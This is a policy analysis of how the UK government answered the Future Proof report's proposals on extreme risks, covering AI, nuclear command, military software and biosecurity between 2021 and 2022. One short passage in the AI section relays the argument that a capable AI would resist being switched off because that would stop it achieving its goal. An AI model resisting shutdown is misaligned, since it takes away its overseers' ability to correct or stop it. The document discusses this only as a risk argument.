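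Most of the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate reflects an expectation that people will be richer in future, so that an extra pound will matter less to them. That assumption is sensible for a railway but not for a disaster that leaves people poorer, and *Future Proof* asked the Treasury to acknowledge that the formula does not work in such cases. This was the stronger of its two points. The Treasury did not adopt the proposal and kept the 3.5% rate in the 2022 edition of the Green Book. The change would have mattered little to the rest of the report, because pandemics and AI accidents could happen within a few years, and discounting makes hardly any difference over so short a period.

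Future Proof argued for a study of the electricity grid because everything else depends on power. In a long blackout, food and medicine would spoil, communications would collapse, and pumps for water and gas would stop. In the worst case, nuclear reactors would melt down. Solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyber attacks could all cause such a failure. Since the country was rebuilding the grid for renewable energy, engineers could make it more resilient at the same time.

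A British blackout would be a catastrophe but would lack the global reach that *Future Proof* requires of an extreme risk, although a severe solar storm could affect many countries at once. *Future Proof* also asked for a study but specified several of its conclusions in advance, including a national network of small, self-contained grids and wireless networks that could repair themselves. In April 2021 the business department announced the nearest official measure, a standard requiring the grid operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a national shutdown and all demand within five days. The standard covers recovery, one of the three subjects of the proposed study, so the proposal was partly adopted at most. The researchers cannot claim credit for that part because the standard came before *Future Proof*.

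### Forecasting, foreign risk officers and a treaty

Ord and colleagues thought better forecasting would help the government spend money on the most serious and likely disasters. They wanted research on predictions that state a probability and can turn out wrong, and on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments, in which organisers score forecasters' predictions. They suggested that Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform already open to civil servants, might lead the work. Haydn Belfield and Tildy Stokes made the same case on the day of the launch, in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*. They claimed that earlier investment in forecasting and metagenomic sequencing might have changed the course of Covid-19. This claim is more plausible for sequencing than for forecasting.

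Future Proof acknowledged that forecasting had mostly dealt with the near term. It is also hard to judge forecasts of rare events. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 unrelated disasters, and one forecaster gives each a yearly chance of 1 in 100 while another gives each 1 in 1,000. The chance that none happens that year is only about 2.5 times as high under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's. Officials would need many years of results to tell which forecaster was more accurate, and a tenfold difference in probability matters a great deal for the budget. Tournaments can still show who is careful and well informed on ordinary questions, and those people may also be better at judging rare ones.

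The government had its platform before the report and did not announce the extensive research programme that Future Proof called for, so, as far as public documents show, it did not adopt this proposal.

*Future Proof* recommended that Britain use its G7 presidency in 2021 to persuade other governments to spend a fixed share of GDP on extreme risks, as NATO members do on defence. It supported a campaign for governments to arrange disaster funding in advance, so that money reaches victims sooner. It also proposed annual meetings at which Chief Risk Officers from around the world would compare risk assessments and ask why some countries had been better prepared for Covid-19. The model for these meetings was the Bank for International Settlements, through which central banks cooperate.

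The network depended on Britain appointing its own Chief Risk Officer. Ord and Dannreuther repeated the proposal in a post for CLTR. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) put it to the government again in February 2022 in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*. Neither the network nor the British role existed by the end of that year.

The most ambitious idea was a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, first suggested by the barrister Guglielmo Verdirame in April 2020. International law covered nuclear weapons and climate change to some extent, but had nothing comparable for pandemics or dangers that had yet to appear. Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to build support among countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand, and to strengthen the treaty with UN Security Council resolutions. Verdirame had originally linked the treaty to an international investigation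 into China's part in the pandemic. Ord mentioned this in his working paper, but *Future Proof* left it out, which was prudent because China can veto Security Council resolutions.

By February 2022 Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer had scaled back their request to "light structures and processes" among UN members, starting with like-minded countries, as a possible step towards a treaty. The government did not take up the broader treaty but supported a narrower one on pandemics, which Boris Johnson and other leaders had called for in March 2021 and which World Health Organization members agreed to negotiate that December.

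## Proposals on artificial intelligence and the official response, 2021–2022

Eight of the 19 recommendations in *Future Proof* concerned AI. Those with cost estimates totalled £42.3 million a year, about four-fifths of the cost of the whole programme. Officials also had less experience to draw on when assessing the researchers' advice about AI than on any other subject.

### Why the researchers worried about AI

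Ord and colleagues sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks, following a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who led research on governing AI at FHI. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance by making realistic fake videos to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Structural risks can arise even when AI works as designed and nobody misuses it. Its spread may put millions out of work, entrench existing discrimination, or concentrate power in a few companies and states.

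Few of these examples meet the report's own definition of an extreme risk, which requires global reach. Ord and colleagues wrote that the AI of 2021 could contribute to extreme risks if people used it widely enough, but they did not explain how. Their strongest argument concerned future systems. Many researchers expected AI to match human intelligence within decades, and there was no reason to think progress would stop there. A very capable system with a badly specified goal might take harmful actions to achieve it. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intend.

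*Future Proof* gives this conclusion without explaining why people could not simply switch such a system off, which is the step most readers would question. Ord had addressed it in *The Precipice*, arguing that a capable system would have a reason to resist because it could not achieve its goal once it was off.

The report's AI forecast was weaker than it looked. Ord and colleagues wrote that hundreds of scientists had answered a survey about when AI would reach human level, and that the median response was 2040. They gave no source, but the date matches the combined median from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. That survey had 170 replies, many of them from people at conferences about human-level AI. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the median for the most-cited AI researchers in the sample was 2050.

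A larger survey by Katja Grace, Dafoe and others, some of whom worked at FHI, was available by 2021. They had asked 352 AI researchers in 2016, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2061. When asked about the full automation of every job, the researchers gave a date more than 70 years later. These forecasts support the claim that human-level AI might arrive within a working lifetime, but they are too sensitive to wording to support a particular year. When Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date for outperforming people at every task was 2047.

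### The sentence on non-aligned AI

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, set out a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower". Most of it concerned skills, data, investment and the spread of AI through the economy, but in the chapter on governance the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The Integrated Review, published six months earlier, had not mentioned the subject.

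The National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) cautiously. It noted that people had promised AI breakthroughs since the 1950s, but that these always remained "about 20 years away". It acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, and said the government's first concern was the effect of systems already in use. But it also said that worry about non-aligned AI was not confined to the fringes of the field, and took the "firm stance" that the government should watch the technology and steer it in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

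The government also made some promises about long-term safety, alongside others on computing, regulation and defence. Some had deadlines.

| Promise in September 2021 | Deadline | Position at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | March 2022 | No public sign of it |
| Assessment of long-term AI risks, coordinated by the Office for AI | None | No public sign of it |
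| Work with security officials and researchers on catastrophic risks | A year or more | A related commitment in the Defence AI Strategy |
| A study of the country's computing needs for AI | March 2022 | Alan Turing Institute study carried out, wider review under way |
| A white paper on regulating AI | Early 2022 | Outline published in July 2022, white paper still to come |
| A Defence AI Strategy, and an account of how the armed forces would use AI | December 2021 | Both published in June 2022 |

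Officials delivered something, though late, on computing, regulation and defence. The promises on long-term safety, which were most closely tied to the AGI sentence, left almost no public trace. The government's first progress report, *National AI Strategy* (2022), usually called the AI Action Plan, came out on 18 July 2022 and was the natural place to report on them. It included items as small as an update to a crop map of England but did not mention AGI, long-term safety or horizon scanning.

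The government may still have acted, since horizon scanning inside Whitehall can be confidential. The Action Plan was also partly a showcase for ministers, who had little reason to advertise an unfinished assessment of a remote danger. But ten months later, a researcher who wanted to hold the government to its statement had no public evidence that it had followed through.

On the same day as the Action Plan, the Office for AI published an outline of how the government planned to regulate AI. The government would not introduce a new law at first. Existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and data protection, would apply common principles in their own fields. These principles included safety, security, transparency, fairness, clear legal responsibility and a way for people to challenge decisions. According to Digital Watch's *UK government issues AI action plan and outlines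 AI regulatory approaches*, officials preferred guidance and voluntary measures and wanted regulators to concentrate on real risks.

That instruction is hard to reconcile with the sentence about AGI, because the danger from a system nobody has built is hypothetical. The structure also left nobody responsible for that danger. A medicines regulator can judge a tool that reads X-rays, but a general system that could do almost anything would not belong to any one sector, and no regulator would have had the job of checking whether its goals matched those of its makers. The sector approach therefore did not address a risk that the government had said it took seriously. The case for the approach was still reasonable for the AI of 2022, since the harm a system can do depends heavily on where people use it, and regulators already knew their fields.

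*UK AI* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright written two weeks later, described the final approach as "still some way off". Officials had promised the white paper for early 2022, then for the end of that year, and it appeared in March 2023.

### Was the language speculative?

Some AI scientists thought that talk of superhuman machines had no place in serious policy. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued this in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016. He had asked 80 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat.

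Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine a few weeks later. They objected that Etzioni had asked in his poll when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Their objection seems right, because governments plan for nuclear waste and sea-level rise on longer timescales than that. But it does not show that much useful work could begin so early. If nobody knows what a future system will look like, research on controlling it may address the wrong kind of machine.

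There is little sign that talk of extinction distracted British officials from present harms in 2021 and 2022, as critics feared it would in 2023. Officials published work on algorithmic transparency and bias and funded research on ethics, but said little more about the government's promises on long-term risk.

The charge also applied less to the proposals in *Future Proof* than to the AGI sentence. The proposals on nuclear command, weapons, testing and military software concerned systems that existed or that armed forces were buying. Tracking progress and hiring experts would be useful whatever one thought about AGI, and a sceptic could have supported both to show that progress was slow. Only part of the proposed research funding depended on taking the possibility of superhuman AI seriously.

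### Tracking progress and hiring experts

Ord and colleagues wanted the government to measure for itself how quickly AI was improving and how people were using it, at a cost of £600,000 a year. They thought ministers would otherwise react to each development after it happened. A new team, or an expanded version of the existing team at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would develop the measures and pay outside researchers to work on them.

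The £600,000 was a small sum. Ord's plan for risk units had put the cost of three AI officials at £260,000, so £600,000 would pay for about seven and leave nothing for the outside research. The proposal was still one of the best of the eight, because almost every later decision about AI depends on knowing what the systems can do. Jess Whittlestone, who contributed to the AI chapter, made a fuller case in an August 2021 paper with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ord and colleagues had thanked a Jack Clark, presumably the same one, for his help with *Future Proof*.

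A few weeks after that paper appeared, the government called for a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". The wording is close to what the researchers wanted. The government also promised horizon scanning but did not commit to new measures of progress or to research funding, so it adopted the proposal only in part. The data that officials reported developing in July 2022 described the size of the AI industry, which shows how many firms sell AI but very little about what AI can do.

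Ord and colleagues proposed a £1.5 million fellowship programme to place AI experts in Parliament and the civil service. It was modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technical specialists in the offices of members of Congress. They also suggested a fund to help agencies pay specialists' salaries, AI scholarships for civil servants like those the Treasury offered in economics, and permanent technical posts in four bodies, including the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office.

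At Ord's rate, £1.5 million would pay for about 17 people, a small number for all of this work. Salaries were probably the larger obstacle, since AI companies could pay experienced researchers several times what a civil servant earned. A fellowship of a year or two might therefore have attracted people who would not take a permanent post, but most fellows leave afterwards, sometimes for the companies that their former colleagues will regulate.

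The government did not adopt the proposal for a scheme to bring AI experts into Whitehall, although it already had schemes for technologists, including the Number 10 Innovation Fellowship. Officials had accepted that there might be a shortage of technical expertise, but in September 2021 the government promised only to evaluate how much it had.

### Nuclear command

The proposal with the highest stakes, which came without a cost figure, was to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack, advise them and carry their orders. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues supported this request to the government by pointing to past near misses. In September 1983, for example, Soviet satellites signalled an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Automation might remove the person who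 could question such a warning, and Ord and colleagues saw no benefit large enough to justify that.

They wanted the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could make a credible promise, make it, and then press other countries to do the same. They also wanted Britain to renounce cyber operations, even for spying, against the nuclear command systems of states that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that finds an intruder in those systems cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable them, and might launch its weapons while it still can.

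In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The statement promised that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons however the ministry used AI in its strategic systems. This promise is much narrower than the researchers' proposal, because it covers only the decision to fire and leaves the ministry free to use AI to detect an attack, assess it or pass on orders. A prime minister could therefore have full political control and still be relying on a false missile warning from a faulty system.

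*Future Proof* cited a recommendation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as similar to its own, but the commission's recommendation concerned only the decision to fire. The commission wanted the US government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The British promise of 2022 is closer to the commission's recommendation than to the one in *Future Proof*.

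Britain went a little further that summer in a joint paper with France and the United States for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The three countries said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and advice, though a person can be involved in a process that AI largely runs. With this commitment and the June promise, Britain partly adopted the researchers' proposal. They had also wanted a formal agreement among more countries, but none existed by the end of the year.

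There are reasons for the government to have stopped short of a complete ban. AI might help to defend command systems against hackers. Britain's deterrent is also less prone to a hasty launch than most, because its missiles are on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so a prime minister could wait for an attack to be confirmed. That lowers the risk of using AI in British warning systems, but it also means Britain would give up less by promising not to do so.

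Secrecy was the harder problem, because a commitment is only credible if others can check it, and the government does not discuss how its nuclear command works. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, later confirmed that only the prime minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons but declined to give further detail, as reported in UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. His colleague Luke Pollard repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*. More than a year after the policy appeared, the European Leadership Network (2023), a security think tank, was still recommending steps for Britain to take, alone and with the other four recognised nuclear powers.

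### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Ministry of Defence's guidance on drones defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. Ord and colleagues thought this came close to requiring human-level intelligence. No weapon in development would have met the definition.

The US Department of Defense set a much lower threshold, counting a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further human action. A drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks any radar it detects would be autonomous under the American definition but not under the British one, because it does not understand human intent. Britain could therefore truthfully say that it had no plans for autonomous weapons while buying weapons that other governments would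 classify as autonomous. This made it harder to negotiate limits at the United Nations, and the researchers asked for a definition close to other countries', as CSER had in 2020.

The ministry responded in June 2022 by setting a rule on human involvement instead. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. A person could supervise the weapon as it operates or set limits beforehand on where, when and against what it can act. The rule is more useful than the old definition because it applies to weapons that someone could build. However, it does not specify how much involvement a given context requires, and it gives diplomats no category to negotiate about.

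Human involvement can also fail. In 2003 the operators of an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down an RAF Tornado, killing both crew members, after trusting software that had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile.

The government did not adopt the proposal for a new definition, though officials did deal with part of the problem behind it. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems was still urging ministers to adopt a working definition. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* referred back to the two documents of June 2022 as the government's overall approach.

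### Testing and regulating military software

Ord and colleagues asked for £200,000 a year to set up tests of computer and AI systems during development, training and early use, then at regular intervals, and once more before retirement. Security specialists known as "white hats" would attack the systems with their owners' permission, looking for weaknesses in the software and hardware and trying to trick the staff who ran them. The armed forces would include such attacks in their exercises.

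Repeated testing matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Engineers can read a conventional program's instructions and work out how it should behave, but a system trained on data has learned patterns that nobody wrote down. It may perform well until it meets conditions unlike its training data, which for a military system could happen on the first day of a war. The researchers added that testers need an incentive to report faults, because a team responsible for delivering a project on time has an incentive to play them down.

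The money would have covered about two staff, enough to write rules and organise a few exercises. According to Hansard, ministers told Parliament in June 2022 that controls would apply to all the armed forces' AI "throughout system lifecycles", which is close to the researchers' phrase. The Ministry of Defence also committed to new methods of testing. The proposal was partly adopted, because the commitment covered defence, while *Future Proof* dealt with government computer systems more broadly. Ministers also did not say that the testers would be independent, which the researchers had argued for because of the incentives involved.

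The Defence Software Safety Authority would have provided some of that independence. The Defence Safety Authority already had branches regulating the safety of vehicles, explosives, medical services and nuclear systems. The new software branch would have cost £5 million a year, assessed systems containing AI and written binding rules for them in a Joint Service Publication, the ministry's usual format for such rules. The proposal also repeated CSER's earlier request that senior officials be accountable for errors in what the ministry bought.

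The Ministry of Defence did not create the proposed separate regulator and instead applied its existing safety rules to AI. A separate regulator could have refused to approve a system that commanders wanted quickly. This is the best reason for creating one, and probably also a reason why the ministry did not. The ministry's new Defence AI Centre was meant to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces, and no new body was responsible for restraining that use. The ministry later issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (V1.1).

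### Computing power and safety research

The most expensive proposal in *Future Proof*, at about £35 million a year, was a fund to give researchers free computing power. The largest AI models needed more specialised chips than any university could afford, so companies decided which questions researchers could study at that scale. Ord and colleagues thought this had shifted research towards short-term aims. The fund would support medical and environmental uses of AI, research on safety and alignment, and outside scrutiny of models built by companies and government. Ord and colleagues noted that the United States was already considering a similar resource.

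It would also have paid for free, openly available alternatives to commercial models. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, because releasing a model openly lets researchers examine it but also gives people who might misuse it a copy that nobody can take back. *Future Proof* did not discuss this conflict, although it recommended elsewhere that scientists treat dangerous AI research as cautiously as work on pathogens.

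In the National AI Strategy, the government accepted that Britain was falling behind other large economies in computing and that the gap between big companies and researchers was growing. It promised a study of the computing the country needed for "AI innovation, commercialisation and deployment", but not for safety. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport then launched the Future of Compute review, which was still under way at the end of 2022. The government had not adopted the proposal for free computing by then. The 2022 Action Plan did contain £35 million for AI, by coincidence the same sum as in the proposal, but it was for helping businesses to use the technology.

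The government had its own report on large-scale computing, and scientists in many fields were asking for faster machines, so the review should not be credited to the researchers. Their distinctive contribution was the safety argument, which officials left out until 2023, when ministers made public computing for AI safety a priority.

The last proposal was to spend more on AI safety research, and it had neither a price nor a target. *Future Proof* listed four subjects:

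- **Alignment:** how to train a system so that it learns the goal its designers want.
- **Robustness:** how to make it behave well in conditions it did not meet in training, or when somebody is trying to fool it.
- **Interpretability:** how to inspect its internal workings and understand why it does what it does.
- **Assurance:** how to show that a system is robust enough for uses where failure would be very costly.

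Ord and colleagues suggested funding this research through the Alan Turing Institute (the national centre for AI), the new research agency ARIA, or a research hub on autonomous systems at Southampton. They argued that it would also help British companies, since customers would want systems they could trust. That argument works well for robustness and assurance, which firms need to sell their products. It is weaker for the alignment of systems far more capable than any on the market, which was the subject most likely to depend on public money.

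In response, the government planned a national research programme that would include work on making AI "responsible and trustworthy", and officials wrote that the programme's emphasis on theory would help with safety. By July 2022 they had reported £8.5 million for research on the ethics and regulation of AI and £117 million towards training new AI researchers. Neither sum was for safety research as the existential-risk researchers used the term, though some of the students would surely work on robustness. The government partly adopted the researchers' proposal but gave alignment no budget of its own.

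### Who influenced the wording

The researchers had more documented contact with officials on defence than on any other part of their AI programme. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, published a week after the strategy itself, seven people from CLTR, CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI, including Whittlestone and Cooke, wrote that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and worked with the ministry on reducing the risks of military AI. They also listed several commitments that they said reflected their recommendations. This is their own account, but ministers confirmed in June 2022 that they had consulted civil society extensively, though they did not name anyone.

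The ministry undertook to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats" from AI, including "extreme and even existential risks". The first phrase also appears in the National AI Strategy of nine months earlier, but the words about existential risk were new. The researchers, whose central concern was existential risk, were reading the ministry's drafts at the time and may well have suggested the addition. Nobody has published the drafts, which might confirm this.

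Whittlestone and colleagues combined their praise with substantial criticism. They worried that the ministry kept stressing the need to adopt AI "at pace" when nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of some systems, and that it planned to rely on rules written for older technology. They pointed out that a simple statistical model that stays fixed after training poses a very different problem from a system that keeps learning in use. They wanted the ministry to say in advance where it would refuse to use AI. They also asked it to hire specialists in AI safety, adopt the three lines of defence, and set up a panel on extreme risks, which they offered to support.

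By the end of 2022 the ministry had not announced such a panel. It had agreed to consider existential risk but had not given anyone the task. The Office for AI had similarly promised to assess long-term dangers without assigning anyone to do it.

There is less evidence about the origin of the 2021 strategy's sentence on AGI. The government credited its AI Council, a group of outside experts from industry and universities, with gathering much of the evidence for the strategy. Whittlestone had advised the Office for AI, which wrote the strategy, and *Future Proof* had come out less than four months earlier. In the section on long-term risk, officials promised to look at the monitoring of AI progress, technical expertise in government and research infrastructure. Ord and colleagues had asked for action on all three, which are rarely grouped together as safety measures.

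Where officials wrote in the strategy that concern about non-aligned AI was not a fringe view, they linked to Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni. Dafoe had since gone on to lead FHI's work on AI governance. The link is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, and stronger than anything in the Integrated Review, because it shows that the drafters knew the field's arguments and relied on one of its articles. But the article was five years old and easy to find, so the link does not show that CLTR or *Future Proof* brought it to them.

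## Proposals on biosecurity and the official response, 2021–2022

*Future Proof* appeared more than a year into the Covid-19 pandemic, yet it gave biosecurity its worst rating. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that the pandemic had changed a good deal, as the government had set up a new health agency, promised a public inquiry and agreed to review its stockpiles. But these steps mostly dealt with natural disease, and Ord and colleagues feared that officials would again prepare for the last pandemic, as they had when they planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

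### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

They mainly argued that outbreaks caused by people, through a laboratory accident or an attack, were a greater worry for this century than natural ones, and that officials should give them similar attention. They gave no figures, but in *The Precipice* Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in ten thousand from natural pandemics and one in thirty from engineered ones.

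Those estimates cover only the very worst outcomes. For outbreaks the size of Covid-19, the historical record suggests that natural causes are more likely, since nearly every known pandemic was natural. Ministers who wanted to prevent the most probable pandemic therefore had good reason to concentrate on natural disease, but for the largest possible disasters they had little to go on except the judgement of Ord and his colleagues.

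The evidence was better for accidents than for attacks. Nelson and Lewis (2020), in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, pointed out that the last known cases of both smallpox and SARS came from laboratories, as did Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak. They added that the influenza strain behind the 1977 pandemic closely resembled samples from the 1950s, which suggests that people caused the pandemic by reintroducing the virus. They also admitted that nobody understood the rate or causes of laboratory accidents well, so the size of the danger remained uncertain.

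Ord and colleagues supported their rating with a comparison to the United States, which had more senior officials with technical training in biosecurity. To their knowledge, Britain's National Security Council, unlike America's, had no permanent biosecurity experts. The comparison is loose because the British council is a committee of ministers, while the American one has a large staff. The American posts were not very permanent either, since the White House closed its directorate for pandemics and biodefence in 2018 and restored it only in 2021.

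### One body for all biological threats

Ord and colleagues wanted one body to be responsible for preparing Britain for "the full range of biological threats", at a cost of £1 million a year. The next major pandemic might be decades away, giving officials time to become complacent or turn to other crises. A permanent body would keep working after ministers lost interest.

The idea of a national centre was almost two years old. In August 2019 fifteen researchers and practitioners met in Oxford to prepare evidence for an inquiry by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. They started with 46 ideas, discussed eight in detail and kept four, including the national centre. Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues (2019) sent these four to the committee in *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*.

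The general election of December 2019 ended that inquiry, and the new committee started again with Covid-19 as its test case. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published its findings a year later in *Biosecurity and national security* (2020). Members found a "striking absence of leadership" of biological security as a whole. Ministers had not re-established the sub-committee to which departments were supposed to report, and audits of departments' preparations were weak. The only top-level exercise for a health crisis in ten years, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, had not tested how well the country could detect disease. Officials did not mention Cygnus in the Biological Security Strategy they published two years later.

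The committee recommended a national centre too, but the successive proposals differed in what the body would do:

| Proposal | Place in the system | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, 2019: National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety | Modelled on the national centre that works to reduce animal experiments | Guidance for laboratories and a better culture of reporting accidents |
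| Nelson and Lewis, 2020: National Institute for Biological Security | Beside government | Countering biological weapons, new defences, responsible biotechnology, training specialists |
| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, 2020: national centre for biosecurity | A cross-government body | Evidence for policy, contributions to the NSRA, staff exchanges |
| Ord and colleagues, 2021: one body, ideally a National Centre for Biosecurity | A new centre, or the UK Health Security Agency | The four priorities of Nelson and Lewis |

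The researchers proposed a national centre to the committee's predecessor fifteen months before the committee recommended one with nearly the same name. Baroness Neville-Jones and Lord Harris, both committee members when it reported, later endorsed *Future Proof*. FHI may therefore have helped to bring the idea into Parliament. But the committee drew on 31 written submissions, and the centre it recommended had a wider remit than the one proposed in 2019, so it could also have reached the recommendation in another way.

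The Joint Committee had wanted a task force in the Cabinet Office to lead on biological security and audit departments, and a separate centre to supply expertise. Ord and colleagues instead asked for one body with "accountability to lead", but described much of its work as that of a think tank. Nelson and Lewis had also left their institute's position unclear, placing it beside government in one passage and within it in another. An institute outside government could criticise departments freely but could not compel them to act.

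The budget also suggests an advisory role. At the staff costs Ord used for his risk units, £1 million would pay for about a dozen specialists. They could write a good plan for new diagnostic tests and keep ministers' attention on the subject, but they could hardly lead efforts to counter foreign weapons programmes, the top priority on their list.

### The government's reply and the UK Health Security Agency

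The government's reply to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy appeared in the committee's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021) on 2 March 2021, three months before *Future Proof*. Ministers neither accepted nor explicitly rejected the national centre. They promised to settle who should be responsible for biosecurity and pointed to the new National Institute for Health Protection. They said a greater focus on human, animal and plant health would be "fundamental". That answer did not mention laboratory accidents or weapons.

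Ministers responded to the task force proposal by restating the existing system, in which the department responsible for a risk prepares for it and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat helps. They thought it "unwise to commit" to a new approach until they had learned all the lessons of the pandemic. They agreed to refresh the Biological Security Strategy regularly, but not every five years as the committee had asked, and said an action plan for it would "likely" follow.

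Ord and colleagues knew about this reply and wrote that the UK Health Security Agency, the new name for the institute, might take on many or all of the priorities instead. The agency, part of the health department, began work in April 2021 and took over its full duties that October. Its job was to protect people from infectious disease and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, so it would help to handle an outbreak whether the cause was natural, accidental or deliberate.

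Other departments were mostly responsible for preventing an attack. The Home Office dealt with terrorism, the Foreign Office with the weapons convention, and the environment department with animal and plant disease. An agency of the health department had no authority over them, and no minister announced a wider remit for it. The government had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2022.

### A prize for spotting unknown diseases

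Clinical metagenomics, which Bostrom had also proposed in 2020, reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Software then finds the closest matches in a database of known pathogens, and a new disease would show up as a partial match. Ord and colleagues wrote that such a test would have identified SARS as the nearest relative of Covid-19, while showing enough differences to reveal a new virus. For about £100 a sample, hospitals could send in samples from any patient they could not diagnose.

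*Future Proof* proposed a single prize of £3 million for the first group to build an interface that turns the raw data from a patient's sample into results a doctor could use. This was a sensible step to target, because a sample contains a great deal of the patient's own genetic material and many harmless microbes, and finding a microbe does not prove that it made the patient ill. But the prize would not pay for a national service. If hospitals sent in 100,000 samples a year, testing them would cost £10 million, which *Future Proof* did not include.

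Ord and colleagues also claimed, without citing a source, that prizes are about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects. One reason they gave was that competitors overestimate their chances of winning and so spend more than they otherwise would. This saves the Treasury money, but the losing teams still pay their own costs, so the advantage to the country as a whole must be smaller.

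The suggestion that metagenomics might have changed the course of Covid-19 is doubtful for Britain. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, nearly three weeks before the first confirmed British cases, so British officials knew what to look for. But according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, they had not seriously considered how to scale up testing, isolation and contact tracing. Routine metagenomics would have helped more in Wuhan some weeks earlier, and it would help Britain most if a new disease began there or arrived unnoticed.

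The government had launched no prize by the end of 2022, so it did not adopt the proposal. Doctors at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London began a pilot in late 2021 that used metagenomics for intensive care patients, but the pilot did not come from a national competition. The researchers' description of the technology later reached government. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* of 2025, the minister Pat McFadden praised the potential of metagenomics to find new pathogens "in the first few patients who become infected, rather than months later", almost exactly the words Ord and colleagues had used.

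### A council and a liaison officer

People who understand dual-use research in biology often have little contact with those who worry about its misuse. Ord and colleagues proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council, where officials, academics and companies would develop policy together. They also proposed a liaison officer to build relationships with the police, the intelligence agencies and laboratories. They estimated the combined cost at £1 million a year.

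The proposals for a council and a liaison officer both came from the Oxford meeting of 2019. Nelson and colleagues had wanted an official and an outsider to co-chair the council, following the model of the existing council for synthetic biology. It would map the risks, find gaps in research and bring biosecurity into the work of research ethics committees. The liaison officer would be based in the Home Office and also deal with amateur biologists, as an FBI agent did in the United States.

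The cost is hard to explain because Ord and colleagues published no breakdown, and a council that mainly holds meetings and an office built around one official would have needed as much money as the national body responsible for every biological threat.

Ord and colleagues also left out the cheapest recommendation of 2019, to make a Home Office minister responsible for dual-use research, which would have needed no new institution. The government had promised a central point of contact for such research in its 2018 strategy. A year later, according to Nelson and colleagues, nobody was doing the job, and it was unclear what researchers, funders and journal editors should each do about risky work. Ord and colleagues may have expected the national body they proposed to take this over, but the government had already declined to create one.

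The government had announced neither the council nor the officer by the end of 2022. It announced a council of that name in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* of 2023.

### Screening DNA orders

In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it posted to a home address in London. Nelson and colleagues noted in 2019 that Britain still had no guidelines, legislation or regulation on screening orders for DNA. In 2020 Bostrom urged the government to require companies to screen these orders.

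Ord and colleagues asked the government to ensure that companies screened all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, to hold imports to the same standard, and to regulate the machines that make DNA. Exporters already needed a licence for desktop versions of these machines. For screening, Ord and colleagues preferred newer guidelines from a project called Secure DNA to the 2017 protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily. The proposals did not include a cost.

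It is unclear how far they wanted to compel companies. They wrote that companies should "be required" to follow the guidelines, but also that Britain should push for regulation if self-regulation could not achieve full coverage. An official drafting a law would have had to choose between these positions.

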